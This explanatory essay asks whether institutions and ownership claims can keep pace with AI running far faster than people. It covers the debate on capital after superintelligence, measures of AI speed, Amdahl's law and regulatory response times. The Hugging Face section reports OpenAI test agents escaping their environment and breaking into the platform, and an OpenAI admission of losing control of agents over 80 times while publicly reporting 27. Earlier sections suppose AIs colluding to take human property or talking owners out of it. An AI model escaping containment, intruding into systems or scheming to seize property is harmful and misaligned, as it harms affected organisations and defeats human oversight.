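# Can Economic and Political Institutions Keep Pace with AI That Acts Thousands of Times Faster than People?

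## The dispute over whether today's ownership claims would outlast advanced AI

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what would happen to private property if people built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Some expect shares in today's AI companies to grow into enormous fortunes. Others think the shares would be worth nothing, because the courts, governments and markets that support them could not stay as they are once the agents making decisions think thousands of times faster than people.

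Part of the dispute is whether a share in an AI company bought today would still be worth anything after superintelligence arrives. Small investors gained a new way to bet on the answer on 19 November 2026, when shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shares offered at $83 opened at $111.50. Anthropic had set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for retail investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages of its securities filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They cover "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and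 the possibility that new models will arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

Ownership claims, such as shares, bonds and land titles, are legally recognised rights to an asset or to the income from it, and they depend on somebody to enforce them. *Keeping capital is the challenge*, an essay on how the general public manages to profit from stock markets, gives as one condition that a stake is easy to defend. If somebody steals the shares, denies the holder a vote or moves the company's assets into another name, the law protects the holder. That protection comes from institutions, which are lasting sets of rules with some means of enforcing them, such as courts, stock exchanges, legislatures and property law itself. After superintelligence, a shareholder would need somebody to run those institutions or their successors and to keep recognising an entry in a register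 from the 2020s.

### The course of the dispute

The current dispute dates from 28 December 2024, when Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across all kinds of tasks. Laine argued that AI able to replace human workers would make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge, while giving society less reason to care about everybody else. "Capital" in the essay includes factories and data centres as well as money.

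Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded soon afterwards in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, giving eight reasons why a permanent aristocracy of early investors might never form. One was that AI could cause so much upheaval that property relations lose all meaning. Another, which Alexander found "pretty likely", was that governments would tax the great fortunes down.

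On 29 December 2025, a year after Laine's essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which most later critics attacked. Its central claim is that if AI brings full automation and nobody imposes a steep, progressive global tax on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs.

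Full automation means that machines can replace human labour in all work, so that labour no longer limits output. In a note of 9 January 2026, Trammell and Patel explained that people might still work, perhaps for very high wages. They require that machines could supply every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. For instance, human athletes could keep performing as long as audiences regard some machine-made entertainment as a fair alternative and do not shift all their spending to human entertainment.

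Critics challenged the essay's assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, listed the premises he thought Trammell and Patel had left unstated: humans remain the main holders of capital, they keep making sensible investment decisions among minds far better than their own, and private property is respected indefinitely and on any scale. Mowshowitz wrote that the conclusion is basic maths if all of this is granted, but he did not grant it.

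In a post on Twitter, the writer Tomas Bjartur rejected the frame shared by Patel and his critics. He found it absurd to imagine that the agents who make history could think thousands of times faster than before without rapid change in political economy, the arrangement of power, law and ownership that decides who controls resources and who receives income. He also thought it insane to expect OpenAI stock to be worth anything in such a world, even if humanity survived. Mowshowitz agreed.

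Simon Lermen made a related argument in *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Lermen argues that property rights are entries in government databases that last only as long as someone powerful backs them, and that a superintelligence would be more powerful than anyone who backs them now.

Alexander gave his second answer in early January 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, aimed at well-off people in Silicon Valley who were telling one another that they had only a few years to escape a "permanent underclass". He placed rule by oligarchs on a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and unlimited plenty, and joked that even there the worst case was owning a moon. He conceded that the tone had been wrong and restated his view soberly in *Open Thread 415*. He wrote that modest savings in the stock market would see a person through,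 but that coups and the gradual loss of human influence remained serious concerns.

Lermen and Alexander also argued directly, in the comments beneath Lermen's post, and much of their disagreement was about what "aligned" means. Aligned AI reliably pursues the goals its makers or principals intend, but the term doesn't specify whose goals those are. Lermen had written about an AI with humanity's interests at heart, and saw no reason why it would preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. Alexander thought companies were more likely to build AI that follows its developer's written specification, which would tell it to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board. He thought money could survive under such AI, partly because the people in charge of the companies and the government are rich and like the present order. A third possibility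 is an AI aligned to one chief executive. Lermen doubts that an executive who commanded a superintelligence would step down because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him. A claim that aligned AI would or would not respect shareholders is therefore unclear unless it specifies whose goals the AI pursues.

The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Lermen set out to refute the view that OpenAI shares will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies, but the people he named hold weaker views than that. Trammell and Patel do expect full automation, but their forecast of who ends up with everything assumes the absence of a tax that they recommend. Lermen concedes in a footnote that Alexander treats the scenario as unlikely. One commenter under the post sketched how a company's board might divide the universe among its shareholders, but gave that outcome a probability of around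 1 or 2 per cent. Most of the defenders claim only that the prospect is possible and worth thinking about. The critics reply that thinking about it in terms of stock and tax policy already assumes away the hard part.

### Governing fast AI and honouring old claims

The dispute conflates two questions. The first is whether institutions can govern fast AI, which means setting rules for it, noticing when it breaks them and stopping it in time to matter. The second is whether whoever holds power after advanced AI arrives would honour ownership claims made before it. Answering the first does not settle the second, because shareholders could lose their claims even if the government stays in charge and could keep them even if it loses control.

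Shareholders could lose their claims even if governments keep control of advanced AI. Suppose governments inspect every large AI system, the systems obey the courts, and elections still decide who makes the law. If a small number of shareholders own the companies that produce most of what the country consumes, voters could back a legislature that cancels every private share in those companies without compensation, amending the constitution if necessary. AI systems could update the share registers the same afternoon. Mowshowitz expects either very heavy taxes or confiscation of the largest fortunes wherever democratic control survives extreme inequality. Alexander had similarly argued a year earlier that voters who now oppose wealth taxes, while the economy still needs capitalists, may be less generous towards immortal plutocrats who do no work.

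Suppose that governments fail. AI systems run the economy and the armed forces, no parliament can alter what they do, and elections decide nothing important. The systems still trade with one another, using the company registers, contracts and payment systems that people set up. A retired teacher who bought shares in 2026 is still on the register and continues to receive dividends. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan describes a milder version of this world, set around 2100, in which AIs do practically all the work and people live off the land and companies they own. The AIs came to share the human property system because for some decades they were better than people at some things and worse at others, and had to work with them. Mowshowitz allows that AIs with property rights could end up with all the capital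 even while respecting human property. He doubts that they would keep respecting it, and thinks they might well join together at some point to take it without full compensation.

An ownership claim can also remain legally valid but be worth very little. Jan Kulveit, criticizing Trammell and Patel's essay in its comments, argued that AIs would come to own most capital and the human share would fall to roughly nothing, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs would know far better than people which kinds to hold. This could happen without any confiscation. Lermen adds that an AI that nominally respected property could still talk its human owners into signing everything away. But a shrinking share of total wealth might still keep a person in comfort if the economy grew enough. By the arithmetic in *Open Thread 415*, $25,000 in the stock market today would be $2.5 million after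 a hundredfold expansion.

Strong institutions can threaten owners as well as protect them. In their essay, Trammell and Patel propose remedying runaway inequality with a tax that states would have to enforce against capital that can move to another country, to international waters or into space. States able to collect such a tax could also take the shares outright. Mowshowitz calls aggressive taxation of wealth the "nice" case of not respecting private property. That seems fair up to a point, but an owner who pays a tax every year and keeps the rest is much better off than one whose shares are all taken.

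Legal scholars have mostly studied whether human institutions would still govern. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the possibility that the human legal order would cease to be sovereign when faced with entities that reason, plan and act faster than humans can comprehend. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to hold several positions in the legal system at once. They will be subject to law in practice, because they make consequential decisions. They will use contracts and courts to deal with people and with each other. And to the extent that they write, interpret and administer the law, they will become its producers and enforcers. That last role makes it hard to tell whether humans have kept control. If one AI system drafts the company statute and another hears the case, a shareholder may win in court without anyone being able to say whether human institutions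 still govern.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument by comparing present fears about AI with Marx's expectations of industrial capitalism. Marx saw real dangers, such as falling wages and the concentration of power, and predicted a crisis. Yet wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and more people share in political power. The paper credits liberal institutions, including property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government, with steering industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. This is some evidence that institutions can absorb a great economic change, though that change took generations. It is much weaker evidence that old ownership claims would last, and may even be evidence against it. If inequality fell and power spread, the institutions may have lasted partly by changing what owners could keep.

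## What acting thousands of times faster means

In arguing against owning OpenAI stock, Bjartur assumes that AI agents think thousands of times faster than people. Writers on AI use "faster" to mean at least four things, and a system can be much faster than people in one sense and barely faster in another.

### Four kinds of speed

Serial speed, which Bjartur's phrase describes, is how quickly one AI system completes a chain of thoughts or actions in which each step depends on the last. Throughput is the total work that all copies of a system do in a given time. If a company runs a million copies of a model, each thinking at the pace of a person, they do a million years of thinking every year and could probably read every commercial contract in a country within days. But they would be little help with a proof whose steps must be done in order. A single copy running a thousand times faster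 would finish that proof in a thousandth of the time, though its total output would only match that of a thousand ordinary workers.

Throughput has grown quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year. Together, these trends could multiply the number of running copies by 25 each year. Companies could also use some of the extra hardware to have each copy do more serial reasoning.

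How long an AI system takes to finish a real task depends on its serial speed, how many steps it takes, and what it has to wait for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generates text at almost the same speed at every effort setting. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a set of measurements by a firm that tests AI models, reports that an average task takes 3.1 minutes at the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes, about six times as long, at the highest. At the highest setting, the model generates five times as much text and gets better results.

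The rate at which AI improves is separate from how fast it acts. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced its GPT-6 Sol model with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, as Artificial Analysis noted. A company can release better models every week without any of them running faster. A model can also run faster without becoming more capable. The programmer Simon Willison described a chip from the startup Taalas that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, far faster than any leading model runs.

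### Converting speed into time

A subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year. An AI that thinks at 1,000 times human speed would do that much in under nine hours. During a four-year term of office, it would do 4,000 subjective years of thinking, slightly more than the time since Hammurabi of Babylon issued his law code.

| Speed relative to a person | A subjective year takes | One day holds | A four-year term holds |
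|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 12 days | 30 days | 120 years |
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 times | 53 minutes | 27 years | 40,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 2,700 years | 4 million years |

The table covers only the speed of thinking, and events in the world may not speed up as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead imagine that events speed up while people do not. If the history of the last century had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At a thousand times the speed, the crisis would have lasted 19 minutes. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and much riskier decision.

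In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge had little doubt that, given some years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" for his captors that would also set him free. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the captors. Vinge called a mind that differs from a human one only in speed "weakly superhuman". He thought speed alone had limits, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would produce any human insight.

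The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "speed superintelligence", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom describes a software copy of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom writes that if a friend dropped a teacup, the fast mind would watch it fall for several hours, though the correct figure for a fall of one metre is about an hour and a quarter. He expected such minds to prefer digital work, because the physical world would seem so slow to them. He also expected them to want to live close together, because a delay of a tenth of a second on a connection between continents would feel like 17 minutes.

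Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from "collective" superintelligence, which comes from many minds working together, and "quality" superintelligence, which comes from thinking better. He also thought that each form could eventually produce the others, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book. If so, these differences matter most early on, before a system that excels in one way has time to build systems that excel in the others.

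### How fast current systems are

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred tokens of English come to about 75 words. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, so a model that generates 100 tokens a second produces words thirty times as fast as a person speaks. To be a thousand times as fast, it would have to generate about 3,300 tokens a second.

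Leading models at their standard speed are well short of that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 generates 62 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, which is nearly 19 times the speed of speech. GPT-6 Astra generates 45 to 49, about 14 times the speed of speech. Both models came out in September 2026 and already have successors. The figures include waiting time, because Artificial Analysis divides the output by the total time of the request, according to its *Comparison of Models*.

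Special service tiers are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that a small group of customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed and 225 times the speed of speech. The model ran on chips from Cerebras, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. By October OpenAI was also offering GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's graphics processors at up to eight times its standard speed, as Harris (2026) reported in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. That works out to somewhat more than 100 times the speed of speech. The fastest result for a very large model is from Cerebras, which ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), at 981 tokens a second, or nearly 300 times the speed of speech (VentureBeat, 2026).

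Small models already generate text more than a thousand times faster than people speak. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second from Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on Nvidia's new Groq 3 LPX hardware. The hardware served one request at a time, which gives the highest speed for a single user. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second on the same model. The Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens a second, about 5,100 times the speed of speech, but that model has only 8 billion parameters and is weak by current standards, which makes it roughly comparable to Vinge's sped-up dog.

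Large models are slower mainly because of memory. Bostrom observed in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A language model does not get that speedup, because it generates tokens one at a time, and the processor has to fetch a large set of parameters from memory for each one. Groq's chips avoid most of this delay by keeping the parameters on the chip. But each chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so Gemma needs around 62 chips and a large model needs more than a thousand.

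Chipmakers also report speed gains for large models. In Nvidia's own measurements, adding Groq chips to its next graphics processors made a two-trillion-parameter model run roughly three to five times faster. Cerebras said its new system would double the token rate of the previous one. If Kimi K2.6's rate also doubled, it would generate text at nearly 600 times the speed of speech.

Small models therefore have a thousandfold serial speed advantage in favourable tests, but for the most capable models that advantage is still an assumption about later systems. The assumption isn't far-fetched, because GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode would need to become only four or five times faster, and the move from standard to Ultrafast was already a larger step than that.

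The comparison with speech is crude because people think things they never say, and a model may need pages of text to reach a conclusion that an expert reaches immediately. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra works for 200 seconds before it begins to answer, and in that time it can generate as much text as a person speaks in 45 minutes. If an expert could have reached the same answer after ten minutes' thought, the model is only three times as fast. Whole tasks also take longer than one would expect from token speeds. In OpenAI's simulations of work on a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

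### Why a faster mind does not speed up everything

Most processes contain steps that faster thinking leaves alone. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job that the processors can share. The formula now known as Amdahl's law applies to any process in which one part gets faster and the rest does not:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

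Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the original. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part shrinks from p to p/s.

Suppose a project takes 20 days, 19 spent thinking and one spent waiting for a laboratory result, so p is 0.95. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, 19 days shrink to 27 minutes, but the laboratory result still takes a day. The whole project is only 19.6 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would barely improve on that, because the one-day wait limits the speedup to 20 times.

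The same thousandfold mind has very different effects on different kinds of work. The durations in these examples are invented to show the arithmetic.

- **A drug trial** takes five years. One year goes on design, paperwork and analysis, and four on recruiting patients, treating them and seeing what happens. With p = 0.2 the trial now takes four years and about nine hours, so it runs 1.25 times faster.
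- **A factory** takes two years to build, half for planning and half for pouring concrete and installing machines. With p = 0.5 the company gets its factory in a year and nine hours, almost exactly twice as fast.
- **A digital trade** takes a person ten seconds to decide on and the network and exchange a thousandth of a second to carry out. With p = 0.9999 the trade runs about 900 times faster.

Even the trade has a slow step. Shares bought on a US exchange normally don't formally change hands until the next business day. That delay isn't physically necessary, and the market's rule-makers could shorten it.

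A commercial test shows how even a small part of a task that does not speed up can reduce the gain from a faster model. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. By the company's figures, reported by the technology site tbreak, Sol was 11 times faster but finished the exam in about 11 hours against Fable's 78, only a sevenfold gain. If 6 per cent of Fable's time went on steps that were no faster with Sol, that would be enough to explain the gap. There are other possible explanations, such as the two models writing different amounts of text.

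According to *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading guide, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes soon become the bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

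People who expect rapid change reply that AI will also change the slow steps. Amdahl's law treats p as fixed, but a capable AI would look for the step that most delays the work and try to remove or redesign it. It might replace an experiment with a simulation, design a factory out of parts that robots can assemble quickly, or persuade a regulator to accept an early blood marker in place of years of follow-up. In the 20-day project, cutting the laboratory work from a day to a tenth of a day would make the whole project about 170 times faster than it was originally. OpenAI describes a modest case among its own researchers, who used to run batches of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning. With the Ultrafast model, they increasingly run several rounds in one working day.

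The reply is convincing for steps that exist out of habit or because nobody has found a better method. It is weaker when the question is what happens over time. A one-week trial can't show whether patients will be alive after five years, and a simulation that could replace the trial would itself need testing against real patients. More copies of the AI can still help by running a thousand trials at once. This would produce far more drugs per year, although each would take as long as before. Limits on chips, energy and building permits could also slow the redesign.

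Even if Amdahl's law limits how much society as a whole speeds up, institutions could still struggle to keep pace. Bjartur's argument depends on rapid change in political economy, which doesn't require everything to run a thousand times faster. If society as a whole sped up by only 19.6 times, a four-year term of office would contain about 78 years of change at the old pace. The change would also be uneven. Trading, software and contract drafting could run hundreds of times faster while hospitals and building sites gained little.

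### Slow people who own capital

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy rebuilt by and for "ems", which are human brains copied into software. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times faster than a person. Most ems work in virtual offices, and fast ems that do physical work use small bodies, because short limbs can move back and forth more quickly than long ones. Hanson expects this economy to double in size every month or so. The present world economy takes roughly 15 years to double, so growth would be about 180 times faster, well below the thousandfold gain in thinking speed.

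In Hanson's account, biological humans cannot compete with ems for jobs, and nearly all of them have to retire. As a group they do well at first, because they start out owning almost all the capital and its value grows with the economy. A holding that doubled every month along with the economy would be worth about 4,000 times as much after a year. But Hanson warns that individuals who own little besides their ability to work may starve unless they have arranged insurance or somebody shares with them.

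He thinks ems would probably leave the retired humans their property, partly because taking it would disrupt laws and markets that ems also rely on. But he expects the era to last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years, and he does not claim to know what comes after it.

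## How quickly institutions change and respond

An institution keeps pace with a fast process if it can respond before the damage becomes too large or permanent to repair. Three steps can delay the response: someone has to notice the problem, legislators or regulators have to make a rule if none covers it, and someone has to apply the rule, for instance by freezing an account or asking a judge for an order.

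Let N be the time it takes to notice, A the time to apply a rule, M the time to make a new one, and H the time until the harm is beyond repair. If a suitable rule already exists, the institution keeps pace when

N + A < H

and if none exists, it has to meet a harder condition:

N + M + A < H

Suppose a thief needs 20 minutes to move stolen money out of a bank's reach. Software that detects the theft within one minute and freezes the account in the next can stop it, but a court order that takes a day is too slow. A new law cannot help with this theft, but it might help with later ones if they still resemble the theft that legislators had in mind. A new rule is therefore useful only if it can be made before the problem changes much.

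Faster AI shortens H only where thinking was the slow step. Whether institutions can shorten N, A and M to match depends on what kind of institution has to act.

### Slow customs and fast prices

The economist Oliver Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, divided social arrangements into four levels according to how quickly they change.

| Level | Examples | How long a major change takes |
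|---|---|---|
| Customs | Traditions, norms, religion | Centuries or millennia |
| Formal rules | Constitutions, laws, property rights | Decades or centuries |
| Governance | Contracts, the organisation of firms | One to ten years |
| Prices and quantities | Share prices, factory output | They adjust more or less continuously |

Each level constrains the one below it. A share in a company depends on all four. It has a price, the company has contracts and a board, company law defines what the holder can demand, and people customarily treat an entry in a register as binding. AI traders can make the price move thousands of times faster without changing the law.

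Williamson suspected that customs change so slowly because nobody deliberately chose most of them and many other arrangements depend on them. People can design formal rules, but he thought major reforms normally take decades. His example was the European Union, which was still at an early stage after fifty years. A war, an occupation, a coup or a financial crisis can break established procedures and briefly make faster reform possible, but he warned that reformers often fail even then.

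Gérard Roland, in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (2004), classified political institutions as fast-moving because a revolution can replace them almost overnight. This is compatible with Williamson's account, because Williamson was asking how often formal rules change and Roland how abruptly they can. A constitution that stands for eighty years and falls in a week fits both accounts. Roland compared the process to an earthquake, in which values and beliefs shift slowly, like the ground along a fault line, until the political system suddenly gives way.

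Roland placed legal systems somewhere in between. A legislature can change a single law overnight, but the law works only if people accept it and expect others to obey it. A parliament could therefore cancel shares in an afternoon, but the belief that people may keep what they have bought would probably take much longer to fade.

He also argued that concentrated power makes political change rarer and more abrupt. English kings had to share power with feudal lords, and the English system adapted gradually. The French monarchy became absolute, and it took a revolution to change it. If AI concentrated power in a few companies or officials, the rules of ownership might stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly, so a decade without change would be poor evidence that shareholders were safe.

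### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law the "pacing problem". The term is the subtitle of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. One chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, regulations have become hard to change and courts are slow. As a result, some problems are governed by outdated rules and others by no effective rules.

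*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a 2024 study of how American social media platforms handled deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. The platforms took them down when somebody reported a breach of copyright, but left them up when somebody reported a breach of privacy. There was a specific copyright law that the platforms could apply quickly, but none for the privacy harm.

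Nagar and Eaves also point out that governments can be slow to notice developments in AI. Many do not follow AI researchers' debates, so the technical information that reaches officials may be months or even years out of date.

### Why some procedures are slow on purpose

Many delays in law and government exist to protect people. Notice tells people that a rule or a court case will affect them, and a hearing lets them answer before an official decides. An appeal gives a second court the chance to correct a mistake by the first. Vetoes and second chambers stop a narrow majority from acting in anger. Elections let voters judge a government by its results.

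These procedures also help make decisions legitimate, so that even the losers accept them. According to Roland, legitimacy is part of what makes a law effective. A faster legislature might produce more laws that people ignore or resist.

Some of the time institutions take protects nobody, however. If a case waits eleven months for a free courtroom, neither side benefits, and more judges could shorten the wait without removing any protection. The same is true of much of the time spent on drafting, translation and sorting evidence, which AI could help with.

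Notice and comment periods are harder to shorten. US federal agencies must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. If everybody affected had a capable AI adviser, ten days might be enough to read the rule and object to it, but thirty minutes would be too short because some people would be asleep.

Elections would lose most of their purpose if they were held too close together, because voters need time to see what a policy does. A government that faced voters every month would have few results to show them, however fast its ministers could think. Members of a second chamber could agree to a bill in an afternoon, but they would be less likely to find its faults or hear from the people it would hurt.

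Hearings and appeals can sometimes come after the action instead of before it. A judge can order somebody to stop doing something within hours and hear the full argument weeks later. This works well when the order is easy to reverse, such as a freeze on an account, but badly when it destroys something. In either case, an innocent person has to live with a mistaken order until the hearing.

### Five years to regulate general-purpose models

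The EU's AI Act shows how long it takes to make a new rule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on such a model, nineteen months later.

The EU's governments and the European Parliament then added rules for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its obligations for developers of these models began to apply a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

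The whole process took five years and three months. Negotiation took about 32 months, and final drafting, votes and publication took another eight. Legislators then allowed two years for companies and officials to prepare. They could have shortened this transition period without cutting any of the debate, but the start would have been less orderly.

AI changed a great deal in the meantime. According to Nagar and Eaves, METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, that length would double nine times in five years and three months, from tasks that take a person one minute to tasks that take more than eight hours.

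Even so, the result was better than the pacing problem would suggest. Legislators noticed that what they were regulating had changed, and they rewrote the law before passing it. Once a law is in force, even one that was slow to pass, officials can apply it to the next problem without needing a new law.

### A bank run that stopped for the weekend

US authorities responded far more quickly to the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. On Wednesday 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise new capital. On Thursday its customers, many of them technology companies, withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday.

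California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of Friday, March 10, 2023, and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000. Most of the money in the bank was above that limit. On Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect every depositor in full, and customers could withdraw their money on Monday.

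Customers withdrew money from Silicon Valley Bank at about 25 times the daily rate at Washington Mutual, which lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days before it failed in 2008. The authorities still responded in four days, because they already had most of the procedures and powers they needed. Regulators close failing banks regularly, and a 1991 law allowed the government to protect uninsured depositors if a failure threatened the whole financial system. Using that power required the agreement of two boards and the Treasury secretary, in consultation with the president, and all of these people could be reached in a weekend.

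The weekend helped because customers could not move large sums while the main payment systems were shut, so the process stopped while the officials deliberated. This had much the same effect as a circuit breaker, a rule set in advance that automatically halts a fast process. Software agents can act at any hour, and later that year the Federal Reserve opened an instant payment service that runs day and night.

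Regulators were less effective at spotting and preventing Silicon Valley Bank's problems than at carrying out the rescue. The Federal Reserve's review in April 2023 found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed. Officials had seen many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them. New rules were slower still. In July 2023 regulators proposed that large banks count certain unrealised losses on bonds against their capital, but they had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2024.

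The authorities protected the depositors but not the shareholders, who lost practically everything. They followed the ordinary rules for failed banks, so this wasn't expropriation. But it is a clear example of institutions handling a fast crisis while ownership claims become worthless.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Officials responded more slowly after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities.

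- **9 to 13 July:** The agents left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they were active for about two and a half days. Hugging Face later reconstructed some 17,600 of their actions, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.
- **16 and 21 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents had carried it out, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts.
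- **31 July:** European Commission officials said that OpenAI had briefed them before going public. So had Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).
- **August:** Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could show that they were safe, as Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) announced.
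- **26 August:** METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
- **September:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, as reported by Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October.
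- **9 October:** The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).
- **6 November:** The Commission sent both companies more specific questions about the incidents.
- **16 November:** California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered and misled the public, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).
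- **24 November:** The Commission received the companies' replies, by the account of KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).
- **4 December:** The Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

The public learned of the break-in a week after it began, and California went to court after 130 days. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test, with the GPT-6 generation.

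Authorities depended heavily on the companies to detect incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents.

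California relied on existing law instead of waiting for a new AI law. It used its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old legal idea about harms to a whole community. The European Commission had the new AI Act, but it was unclear whether the Act covered the case. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, and experts doubted that it applied, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Such disputes can make applying an existing rule almost as slow as writing a new one.

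Comparing the 130 days directly with the four-day bank rescue would be unfair, because the break-in was over before California knew about it. The suit could only punish OpenAI and change how it behaves in future, and a few months may be quick enough for that. OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards since July and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

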